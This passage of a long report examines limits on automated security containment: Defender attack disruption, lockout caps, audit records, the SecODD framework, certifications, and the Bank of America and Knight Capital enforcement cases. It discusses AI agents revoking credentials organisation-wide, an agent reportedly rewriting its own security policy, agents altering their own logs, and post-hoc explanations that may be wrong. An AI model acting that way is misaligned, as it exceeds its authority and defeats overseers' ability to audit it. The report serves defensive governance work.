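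A countdown could work for the clerk too. The system could warn her that her session will end in two minutes unless she confirms her identity. It would have to send the warning to her phone, because a message in the suspicious session might reach the thief.

### What Microsoft Defender does by default

Automatic attack disruption, the part of Defender that takes these containment actions, is a useful example because Microsoft documents it in some detail. It disables accounts and isolates computers without human approval. Microsoft develops the detectors, so customers don't write the rules. Microsoft runs the detectors in audit mode first, then releases them gradually.

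According to the documentation, isolation of a computer is time-limited, and staff can undo every automatic action. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* adds that the isolation feature, still in preview, is meant for employees' workstations. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that customers can exempt particular users, device groups and network addresses, but advises against it because each exemption weakens the defence. To opt out altogether, a customer has to open a support case in the Defender portal, so opting out can't serve as an emergency halt.

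Some settings limit automation less than their names suggest. Microsoft recommends full automation for groups of devices, but customers can choose a "Semi" level, at which some repairs need approval. Attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. Similarly, the list of exempt accounts doesn't apply to responses triggered by detections that the customer has written, according to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*.

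None of this documentation mentions a cap on how many accounts the system may disable. The product may have one, but customers can't set it or plan around it.

### What the evidence shows about these limits

Microsoft says that, based on production data, it keeps confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher, where confidence means the precision of its detectors. If that holds for a given customer, the case for acting at once is very strong, since even the payments account in the earlier example had a threshold of only 33%. But Microsoft gives no counts, and an average over many customers doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If 100 of 10,000 actions are wrong, the errors could be one lockout at each of 100 companies or 100 lockouts at one company.

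In a case study from the company QNET, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting an attack. That is well within the average breakout time. Defender took 102 seconds to decide, 14 to start the response and 12 to finish it. Two of Microsoft's detection engines had raised the alarm within the same second, and the isolation was set to end automatically. This is a single successful case chosen by the vendor, so it is evidence of Defender's speed but not of how often it isolates the wrong computer.

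An independent test produced a much worse result. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examined whether an attacker could turn such a defence against its owner. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a small test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attack across several of them. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

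A laboratory test with eighteen accounts can't show how often this would happen in a real company, or whether Defender behaves the same way in a large one. It does show that a system with high precision can still make a network unusable. Defender was right that somebody was attacking, so these lockouts could reasonably count as successes when its precision is measured. Capping lockouts at five accounts, or protecting an administrator account, would have kept the network usable. Enriquez calls for system-wide limits and for safeguards that take account of privileges.

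CSO Online also reports his account of a real incident in spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but said customers should leave attack disruption on and adjust it for particular users and devices, because even minutes of delay can be damaging.

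There is also little evidence on limits in other kinds of system. Malik, who works in networking at Microsoft Azure, reports that fewer than 5% of the agents' repairs were unnecessary and that none of the unnecessary ones affected customers. He doesn't say how many repairs there were or compare them with repairs made without the limits. The agents also repair faults such as broken routers, while a security system has to respond to attackers who may try to exploit it.

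### Official guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance recommends strict control of agents' privileges, gradual deployment and human approval for high-impact actions. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks.

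Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 that resembles Ghanem's approach (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the framework's factors for judging an agent's risk include how reversible the agent's actions are and how much error the field can tolerate. Under the framework, organisations should limit agents' autonomy and access to tools, and define checkpoints where a person must approve (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

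This guidance is sensible, but requiring approval for high-impact actions doesn't prevent a mass lockout if the company judges each action separately. Disabling one clerk's account is a low-impact action, so the software could disable 20,000 accounts and stop the company from working without ever taking a step that needed approval. A cap prevents this by treating the twenty-first lockout in an hour as a high-impact action. The guidance is about AI agents, but an ordinary playbook that disables accounts needs the same limits.

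### When a reversible action does lasting harm

Reversing a lockout doesn't undo all of its effects. Even if rollback restores the clerk's account by lunchtime, the morning's payments will be late. An employee whose wages arrive late may miss a rent payment, and a customer's deal may fall through.

Ghanem's main condition for L3 is weak because it leaves out consequence, so an urgent and reversible action qualifies however much harm an error would do. His definition of L3 does restrict it to actions of "bounded consequence", and owners should read the two together. He also asks that actions be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate, but that may be much longer than the person locked out can tolerate.

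The envelope's owner can account for this by asking how long each group of users can manage without access. If that time is shorter than the tested rollback time, the software should use a milder action or wait for approval. For the payroll clerk, this might apply only on the two working days before payday. A thief may also prefer those days, so somebody has to be available to answer approval requests quickly.

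### When the attack is as large as it looks

If thieves control 2,000 accounts, software capped at twenty lockouts an hour needs 100 hours to disable them all. This delay was the main argument for full autonomy, and it is a serious one. Attackers can also use up the cap by provoking twenty lockouts on accounts they don't need. And blocking one account rarely ends an attack. In an intrusion Microsoft described, Defender cut off an administrator's account, and the attacker then tried to reset the passwords of that account and others.

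Software that reaches its lockout cap can still protect the remaining flagged accounts by asking their users for a second factor. It can also call the person on duty, who can raise the cap after checking for evidence of a real attack. A separate allowance for the most dangerous accounts prevents decoys from using up the lockouts those accounts may need. The delay in locking accounts then matters mostly for those held by thieves who can pass the second check and those used by programs that can't answer one.

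If nobody is on duty, the company has to choose between the two risks in advance. A business that could survive a day with its staff locked out but not the loss of its customer database might reasonably set a very high cap for accounts that can reach the database, while a hospital might set a very low one.

### Envelopes that grow

A year without a mass lockout is weaker evidence than it seems that a system's limits can be safely loosened. A fault that causes a mass lockout once every three years on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in any given three years. Thousands of correct lockouts show that the detector works well on ordinary days, but they are little evidence of what it will do when its data is faulty.

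Ghanem expects envelopes to widen, and prefers that to having people approve more actions with less care. But he insists that a person make each change and that the record name that person. Malik's more permissive system promotes agents automatically after a sustained period of good performance, and demotes them when too many repairs fail. Automatic demotion is a good idea, since it can only reduce the software's powers. Automatic promotion is riskier for a SOC, partly because Malik counts a low rate of human overrides in the agent's favour, and the rate can also be low because reviewers are complacent.

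An envelope can widen without the deployer deciding to widen it. A vendor may improve a detector or add a new containment action to a product that the deployer approved a year ago, as Microsoft did when it added device isolation to attack disruption. The owner should find out whether new actions are switched on by default, and can give the envelope an expiry date. After that date, the software goes back to asking for approval until someone reviews the current version and signs off on it again.

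## What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

The owner of an action envelope needs to be able to check later whether the software stayed within it, and so does anyone outside the company who has to judge the result. Suppose an auditor visits the payroll clerk's company in March and picks her November lockout from a list. By then the analyst on duty has left, the vendor has updated the detector twice, and the clerk remembers only that it was payday. The auditor has to rely on what the company recorded at the time.

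### Six questions about one lockout

Many systems would give the auditor a line like this:

`2026-11-27 09:20:41 UTC | account disabled | target: payroll-clerk | by: svc-security`

The line shows that the lockout happened and when. But "svc-security" is a service account, and perhaps five tools sign in with it. The auditor can't tell which of them disabled the clerk's account, why, or whether it had permission.

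An adequate record answers six questions. The details in this one are invented.

| Question | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| What acted? | Containment agent 07, under an identity that no other program uses |
| Under whose authority? | Version 14 of the envelope, which the head of security approved on 2 November. It allows twenty lockouts of ordinary staff an hour, and this was the third |
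| On what evidence? | Both sign-ins, with times, addresses and devices; a risk score of 0.91 against a threshold of 0.85; no reply from the travel calendar |
| With which versions? | Version numbers of the model, its instructions, the detection rule and the playbook |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Name of the supervisor on duty, who received an alert at 09:20:42 and acknowledged it at 09:24; halt control last tested on 20 November |
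| How did staff undo it? | An analyst phoned the clerk, who was using a VPN, then enabled the account at 11:47 and restored its group memberships at 11:52 |

Nobody can fill in the last row when the lockout happens, so in practice the record is a series of entries with the same case number.

Other published lists of what to record largely agree with this one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each record identifies who acted, under what authority and policy, on which resources and with what outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the plans an agent rejected and the influence of any information it looked up. It makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers for configuring and protecting it. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations* also lists whether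 a human could have overridden the action.

Implementations can easily fall short of these recommendations. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of software designs for AI agents, recommends recording why the agent acted and linking that record to the request that triggered the action. But in its sample code, the entry written before each action contains only the time, the session, the name of the action and the stage it has reached.

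### Where records go wrong

ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related fields. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. The poll covered all kinds of AI, so results for security teams may differ.

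Shared machine identities are a common reason an explanation fails. At a Microsoft event in 2025, engineers acknowledged that separate identities for AI agents were still in development. Security Boulevard's report concluded that, until those identities arrived, automated actions would lack the attribution trail that a human analyst's actions leave. Customers of Microsoft's Sentinel, a SIEM product, could already trace the connections it drew between users and devices back to the raw logs. This helps an auditor check the evidence for a lockout but doesn't identify who decided to let the software act. Software can't be accountable, so the record should name the person who approved the envelope, even though Security Boulevard's report claims that an automatic lockout shifts liability to "the algorithm itself".

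Missing inputs cause trouble even when the auditor knows which program acted. A company may keep the risk score of 0.91 but delete the sign-in logs after 90 days, and the database that placed the clerk's network address in São Paulo may have changed since. The software therefore has to save the data it used at the time, and note any source that didn't reply. (Administrators in the Entra lockouts had alerts without the underlying data, which is partly why they disagreed about the cause.)

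*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and details from login tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The safeguards it lists are encrypting individual fields, restricting who may read them and for what purpose, and managing how long the company keeps them.

The version numbers can also be misleading. If a vendor changes a hosted model without changing its name, the company's settings look the same even though the model may behave differently. Camilotti's *AI Governance in the SOC* recommends contracts that require vendors to be open about model updates, retraining schedules and declining performance.

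A company's own staff can leave a similar gap. If an analyst raises the cap from 20 lockouts an hour to 500 during an attack on Saturday night and puts it back on Monday, an auditor who looks at the policy in March will find a cap of 20. The analyst may have been right to raise it, but the auditor needs to know who did so and when. Change control, the procedure for requesting, approving and recording changes to a system, should therefore cover the envelope as well as the code. It should also stop the software from changing its own envelope. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* repeats as fact the unverified story of an agent that did this by rewriting a company's security policy.

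### Logs that the agent can alter

If an agent can edit its own log, an intruder who takes over the agent can erase the evidence. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

A common technique is the hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. The fingerprint of each log entry is calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

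hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters entry 300, h₃₀₀ changes, and so does every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to store copies of recent fingerprints somewhere the agent can't write to.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the agent wrote it, or that the agent omitted an entry. To detect either problem, the auditor needs a second log from a different system. The identity provider, for example, can keep its own list of the accounts it disabled, and any account missing from the agent's log needs an explanation.

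*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes its tamper-evident records as "complete by construction" and cites the design itself as the evidence. The claim would be more convincing if an outsider had reconstructed a real incident from such records.

### Explanations written afterwards

If the auditor asks the agent in March why it disabled the clerk's account, it will produce a fluent answer, probably about São Paulo. The language model generates this answer from the question and whatever records it has been given, with no memory of the computation that led to the lockout, so the answer can be plausible but wrong.

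Reasoning that the agent wrote down before it acted is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because nobody could have adapted it to fit the outcome, but it may still omit something that influenced the decision. The auditor can test an explanation that cites the São Paulo sign-in by rerunning the case without it. If the agent still disables the account, the sign-in can't be the whole explanation.

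### Whether variable outputs prevent an audit

Kaspersky, which sells security software, argues that language models' outputs are partly random, often can't be reproduced, and often come without an explanation. It concludes that an autonomous security operations center "will likely struggle" to pass compliance audits, but it gives no example of a failed audit.

The argument rests on a confusion between reproducing a decision and reconstructing it. An auditor can reconstruct the clerk's lockout without rerunning the agent and getting the same result, as long as the records show what the agent did, on what evidence and with whose permission. Human decisions aren't reproducible either. An analyst who disabled an account on a busy day might have left it alone on a quieter one, and auditors examine such decisions from the case notes. So Kaspersky's conclusion holds for an agent that keeps poor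 records, but not for agents in general.

An audit takes more work when outputs vary. With a fixed playbook, an auditor can often test one lockout, check that nobody has changed the code, and reasonably assume that it treats similar cases the same way. With an agent, the auditor has to sample the lockouts, as with human decisions. If 25 randomly chosen lockouts are all justified, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. The auditor would need about 60 lockouts without an error to bring that figure below 5%.

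The auditor can also learn from how much the agent's decisions vary. If the company saved the clerk's case, including every reply the agent received from its tools, the auditor can rerun it a hundred times on the same version of the model. If the agent disables the account in 97 of the runs, the lockout was its normal response to this evidence. If it does so in only 55, the agent was almost as likely to leave the account enabled, and the envelope's owner should have to explain why software may lock people out on such evidence. The auditor cannot run this test if the vendor has withdrawn the old model.

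Accountants have a similar problem with AI in financial reporting. FEI (2026), an association of finance executives, published a framework for validating an AI system's results instead of trying to audit its inner workings. Its methods include human checks, test cases with known answers and comparison with a second model. A SOC could apply these methods to past alerts whose true cause it knows. This would measure how often the system is right, but it can't show whether the system had good grounds to lock out the clerk, so the company still needs the record of her case.

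Kaspersky's remedy is to let an AI model investigate but have ordinary fixed code decide on serious actions, which it claims satisfies SOC 2, a widely used audit standard. This helps less if the code, like many playbooks, acts on a model's score, because a language model that gave the clerk's sign-in 0.91 might give it 0.80 next time, which is below the threshold.

### SecODD: a framework for auditing automated defence

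In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose a way to turn most of the six questions into checks that a company passes or fails. They borrow the term "operational design domain" from self-driving vehicles, where it means the conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which a vehicle may drive itself.

For a security system, the company declares a domain made up of four things: the assets the software may act on (A), the times when it may act (T), the sensitivity of the data involved (D) and the defensive actions it may take (P). In symbols,

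ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P.

The domain is the part of the set of all possible combinations that the company authorises. In the paper's example, the software may isolate test computers during supervised normal operation. Two people must approve before it revokes access on production accounts, and it may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. Maintenance periods are outside the domain. If the software lacks up-to-date information about planned changes, it may only give advice. The company can also define exceptions, such as temporarily allowing the software to isolate a production machine when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check.

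This is an action envelope under another name, but it has no cap because the number of targets isn't one of its four dimensions. Kang and colleagues treat a missing cap as a fault in their lockout scenario, so it would make sense to include one in the declaration.

The software is always in one of four control states.

| State | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Propose an action, which a person must approve |
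| s₁, reversible automated | Act alone if staff can roll the action back within a set time |
| s₂, high-impact automated | Take serious actions that the company authorised in advance, with a compulsory review afterwards |
| s₃, halt | Nothing beyond a minimum level of authority |

The framework requires two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between organisations. A mass lockout would therefore need human approval, although the description of s₂ suggests that serious actions need no approval when they are taken.

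The intervention probability, P_int, puts a number on whether anyone could have stopped the software:

P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within the time limit, given state s at time t.

A company estimates P_int from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override worked and who was on call. If staff stopped the software in time in 30 out of 40 night drills, P_int at night would be about 0.75. Few companies seem ready to calculate this. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

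Evidence completeness is the fraction of the required records that are available when an incident occurs. Those records include the original alert, the confidence scores, the commands carried out, any overrides, and the versions of the model and policy. Kang and colleagues also want an "AI bill of materials", an inventory that lets an investigator trace an action to a particular model, prompt or playbook. The records go to a store that the agent can't rewrite, preferably over a one-way connection.

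By default, a company passes if its evidence completeness is at least 0.95. A company that needs 20 records can therefore pass with one missing, even if the missing record is the alert that triggered the lockout. The default for human oversight has a similar weakness, since it requires only 95% of overrides to come within the time limit. Five per cent of a week is more than eight hours, so a company could leave one night shift a week unstaffed and still pass. Operators can change both thresholds. Some records should probably be compulsory whatever the overall score.

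### An accountability formula that doesn't set damages

After an incident, Kang and colleagues combine three findings into one number:

L = α · 1[action outside the domain] + β · (1 − P_int) + γ · 1[safe harbour violated]

Each 1[...] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. A higher L means stronger evidence that the deployer is accountable.

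The "safe harbour" is a set of seven conditions. The company must have

- a declared domain with a list of forbidden actions
- advance authorisation and timely human review for high-impact actions
- independent testing
- tamper-evident logs
- prompt installation of safety-critical updates
- regular rehearsals of override and rollback
- incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Despite the name, meeting them doesn't give the company legal immunity. It provides evidence that the company took due care.

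If all three weights are 1, an action inside the domain with a P_int of 0.9 and no violation gives L = 0.1. An action outside the domain that nobody could have stopped, at a company that also violated the safe harbour, gives L = 3.

Kang and colleagues call L "a measurement model, not a damages function". It does not account for money or the number of people affected, so locking out one clerk can produce the same L as locking out 20,000 employees. It also covers only the deployer. For the vendor and outside service providers, an investigator has to compare what each had the authority and duty to do with the evidence of what it did. The formula is mainly useful as a checklist, because each term points to particular documents. Adding the terms together is harder to justify without a reason for the chosen weights.

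### The clock-drift lockout

The paper's lockout scenario begins with routine maintenance that leaves a server's clock wrong. An authenticator app calculates a one-time code from the current time, usually counted in 30-second steps, and a secret it shares with the server. The server does the same calculation and compares the results. If its clock is two minutes fast, it is four steps ahead and will normally reject codes that users have typed correctly.

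An agent that protects the company's credentials detects a burst of failed codes. It classifies them as credential stuffing, an attack in which someone tries large numbers of stolen passwords. The company has authorised the agent to revoke credentials across the whole organisation, and the agent does so.

An investigator who follows SecODD starts with the control state, which is s₂ because the action has a high impact. The action was outside the declared domain, which didn't cover clock drift during maintenance. From the evidence on each party's role, the investigator finds four more faults: the agent received no signal that maintenance was under way, nobody had evaluated it on clock drift, the alert to staff came late, and no cap limited how many accounts the agent could affect.

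The human-oversight check fails because staff heard about the revocation only after it had happened. The first two terms of L are therefore positive and, with weights of 1 and no chance of intervention, add up to 2. Kang and colleagues don't discuss the third term for this scenario, but the safe-harbour condition on timely human review seems to have failed too, which would raise L to 3.

The agent then loses its default power of organisation-wide revocation, and any high-impact action on accounts needs approval from both a SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system. At any sign of clock trouble or maintenance, the agent must either limit itself to giving advice or halt. Milder measures remain available, such as slowing sign-in attempts, blocking particular sources or asking for further proof of identity. That proof shouldn't be another time-based code, because the server would reject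 it for the same reason. Intruders may also learn to attack during maintenance, so someone has to be on duty while the agent is restricted.

The faulty clock could also complicate a real investigation, because the same server may have put the wrong times on its log entries. SecODD's logging requirement includes a check that timestamps are valid.

In the paper's other scenario, an agent isolates an important server because an approved bulk migration of files looks like ransomware. The evidence, human override and rollback all pass, but the action is outside the domain because nobody entered the migration into the software. A company can therefore be at fault even if it keeps excellent records.

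Kang and colleagues wrote both scenarios and applied their own rules to them, so the results are illustrative and were not measured in a working SOC. The lockout scenario also assumes a company that gave its agent a power the framework's own example forbids, so it was bound to fail. A better test would be to give two auditors the records of a real lockout and see whether they independently reach the same findings.

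### What current standards ask

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. The company describes its own system and controls, and the accountant tests them against general criteria. A vendor whose software disables accounts without approval can therefore get a clean report if its controls are suitable and work as described.

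The SOC 2 criteria may soon deal with automation more directly. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA has proposed new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring and the risks of automated decision-making. Points of focus help an auditor apply a criterion but aren't requirements. The consultation closes on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA has also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system. Customers would benefit if the description had to list the actions that software takes without approval.

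A vendor's SOC 2 report also doesn't cover how a customer uses the product. The vendor's auditor won't have checked, for example, who set the cap at the clerk's company. Camilotti calls reading such a report due diligence and distinguishes it from due care, which requires continuing human oversight and records of what the system did and why.

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and its controls include logging and change management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar requirements for managing AI. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, not an agent's behaviour. A certificate may show that a company has a procedure for approving envelopes without showing that any particular lockout fell within an approved envelope.

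Kang and colleagues reviewed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's 2025 recommendations on incident response and other frameworks. They concluded that none specifies how to decide whether a containment action was within its authorised limits, whether a qualified person could have intervened in time, or what counts as evidence of due care. They have some interest in finding this gap, because they designed SecODD to fill it.

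A standard doesn't prohibit something just by leaving it out. An auditor can treat the agent like any other user with powerful access, and ask who granted that access, who approved changes to it and whether the logs are complete. In the ISACA journal article *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, Kale (2026) expects most organisations with AI agents to have some controls already, perhaps approval for high-impact actions, activity logs or role-based access. An auditor can use role-based access to establish that the agent was able to disable the clerk's account, but needs the envelope to judge whether it should have done so.

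A newer certification, AIUC-1, does examine individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms, the certification combines an independent review of production code, configuration and logs with thousands of hostile prompts that AIUC runs itself. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

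*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises several doubts about the certification's independence. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, while AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. AIUC replies that it would lose money on insurance claims if it certified bad agents. That incentive is real, but it is strongest for losses that AIUC's policies cover, which may not include a clerk's lost morning of work.

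The AICPA has nevertheless partnered with AIUC on the certification, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators*, in the Journal of Accountancy, had already predicted that AI evaluations would resemble SOC examinations in some respects.

California is introducing compulsory cybersecurity audits with stricter rules on evidence. McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) gives 2027 as the first audit period for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue that either handle large amounts of Californians' personal data or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. An independent auditor must assess 18 areas and test the evidence instead of accepting management's word that controls work. A paper review can miss a great deal, as control reviews at the trading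 firm Knight Capital did before its software ran out of control in 2012.

The law firm expects regulators to apply a similar test under California's separate rules on automated decisions. If a company claims that people meaningfully review its software's decisions, regulators will probably ask for override rates and training records. A written policy may not be enough if reviewers agreed with the software nearly every time.

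## How regulators have judged damage done by automated systems

In September 2020, Bank of America stopped investigating many of the claims from unemployed people about payments they hadn't made, and let a simple filter reject them instead. Two US regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), later fined the bank a total of $225 million. In 2013, a third regulator fined the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software had mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares.

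Both firms let software follow fixed rules without approval, as many playbooks do, though neither case involved a security operations centre or an AI agent. The regulators published detailed accounts of what the software did, what the staff knew and which safeguards the firms lacked.

### Three fraud flags

Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for twelve states onto prepaid debit cards. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), its settlement with the bank, the bank at first investigated when a cardholder reported an unauthorised payment. Staff might compare where the payment was made with the cardholder's home and habits, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder.

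Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and many were dishonest. The CFPB press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes thieves who stole from genuine cardholders, and criminals who obtained benefits by fraud and then filed false claims to get more.

On 28 September 2020, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim matched any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, rejected the claim and froze the card account. The cardholder couldn't access the benefits already in the account, and the bank wouldn't accept new ones.

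Acting on a single match makes false positives more common. If each indicator wrongly matches 5% of honest claims, independently of the others, at least one of the three will match about 14% of them. Requiring two matches would reduce that to 0.7% but let more fraud through. These rates are invented, since the CFPB published neither the indicators nor their error rates. It found that the bank relied on the filter alone to decide claims from more than 100,000 cardholders, and it counted about 188,000 claims from people the bank had wrongly turned down. It didn't report how much fraud the filter correctly stopped, so the order doesn't show how often the filter was right.

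The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that deciding whether there was fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

The bank had $2.5 trillion in assets, so "unmanageable" probably meant unmanageable with the staff it had. The 188,000 claims arrived over about 250 days, or roughly 750 a day. At twenty minutes each, they would have required about 250 hours of work a day, or 31 people on eight-hour shifts. At two hours each, they would have required nearly 190 people. The true workload was larger because the bank would also have had to investigate the fraudulent claims. This was a real problem, since hiring and training that many investigators in a pandemic would have taken months.

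Between 4 October and 2 December, the bank's systems also failed to freeze accounts as intended when the filter rejected claims, and the bank didn't notice. After discovering the failure, it froze the accounts on about 17 December, except where it had reversed its decision or the cardholder had a pending request for reconsideration. Some of these accounts had stayed open for more than ten weeks after the filter flagged them, so the bank had time to check at least some of them before locking people out.

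The bank also ran the filter on old claims. Between April and September 2020, it had investigated more than 11,000 claims from Californians and permanently refunded the money. The filter, which relied on three crude indicators, flagged these claims, and the bank took the refunds back even though people had already looked at the evidence. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for cardholders who asked it to reconsider.

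### Recovery through an overwhelmed agency

A Californian with a frozen account generally had to prove her identity again to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which paid the benefits, before the bank would restore her access. In July 2020, EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or one call per worker every thirty seconds of a forty-hour week. In August, it answered and resolved only 1% of its calls.

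Bank of America could therefore add people to a recovery queue while EDD determined how quickly they left it. The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that EDD couldn't cope. The bank had met with EDD dozens of times that summer, yet it launched the filter without telling EDD about it or about the freezes.

Cardholders had trouble finding out what had happened. The bank's rejection letters didn't mention the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, but some people never received one. Those who phoned could wait for hours, and the bank's agents wrongly told some of them that EDD had ordered the freeze. The only way to avoid going through EDD was to complain of hardship through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media, and even that worked only if the complaint reached the bank's executives.

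People went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

On 18 March 2021, the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. Cardholders couldn't use a blocked card either, but they could get it unblocked by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The filter continued to reject claims on its own until 8 June.

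### What the regulators objected to

US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The CFPB found that the bank's treatment of Californians met this test. It reasoned that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury because they had to go through EDD and received conflicting information.

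This finding covers the period up to 17 March 2021, although the filter kept rejecting claims for nearly three more months. On 18 March, people could start verifying their identity with the bank. The CFPB didn't explain its cutoff date, but the choice suggests that an automatic restriction is easier to defend when the people it affects can get it lifted quickly.

The rejections themselves broke a different rule, which requires a US bank to investigate reasonably when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, and at least to review its own records of the alleged error. The CFPB found that running a claim through the filter didn't meet this duty, so the bank was still breaking the law after it had improved the recovery route. The agency classed the reversal of the 11,000 refunds as "abusive" because the bank had taken unreasonable advantage of customers who had already been told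 the matter was closed and couldn't protect themselves.

Under the order, the bank may not reject a claim or freeze a benefit account solely because of an automated fraud filter. It must consider all relevant information when it investigates and generally let Californians verify their identity with the bank, including at its branches.

These terms don't require a person to approve each freeze. The bank could perhaps comply by having software check a flagged account against other records, as long as this was more than another fraud filter. The ban covers freezes but doesn't mention blocks, the milder measure that the bank adopted in March 2021. Under this wording, the bank may still block a card automatically if doing so doesn't break the general law.

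The bank also had to pay the people it had wrongly turned down the value of the disputed payments, plus a lump sum for the time they had spent without access. Anyone who had lost more could ask for an individual review by an independent administrator. The bank had to keep records of how long it had restricted each account, information needed to calculate the lump sum. The CFPB expected the redress to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

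Its fine was $100 million, and the OCC's was $125 million. Together the fines come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, before redress. That is six times the $200 cost assumed earlier for wrongly locking out an ordinary employee, so a bank that used the $200 figure to set its threshold would have blocked far too readily.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, looked more at how the bank had run the programme. It found deficiencies in operational processes, risk management and internal controls (OCC, 2022). Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, lists internal audit as another deficiency. According to Compliance Chief 360's *BofA Faces $425 Million in Penalties from Two Enforcement Actions*, the bank had to assess its risks, including "capacity limitations", and review whether its fraud rules were adequate. If it had assessed capacity properly before September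 2020, it would have had to ask how EDD could verify thousands of extra people.

### Whether the orders still stand

Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, reported the termination of the OCC's order in June 2026, and RegReport's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) also lists it. According to OCC (2026), the agency ends an order when the bank has complied with all of it, or when any unmet parts are outdated, irrelevant or included in a new order. Termination alone therefore doesn't show that the bank did everything the OCC required.

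The CFPB's order runs until at least 14 July 2027, unless the agency ends it early. As of 24 June 2026, the CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, showed no sign that it had. An early end wouldn't be surprising. Banking Dive reports that in 2025 the CFPB released several firms from other orders early, including Bank of America from one about mortgage data. Once the order expires, the bank will no longer be under a specific ban on freezing benefit accounts solely because of a filter, though its general duties to investigate claims and avoid unfair practices will still apply.

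### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Bank of America's filter mostly worked as the bank had designed it, whereas Knight Capital's software did something nobody at the firm wanted.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The following history comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued to settle the case.

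- **2003:** Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
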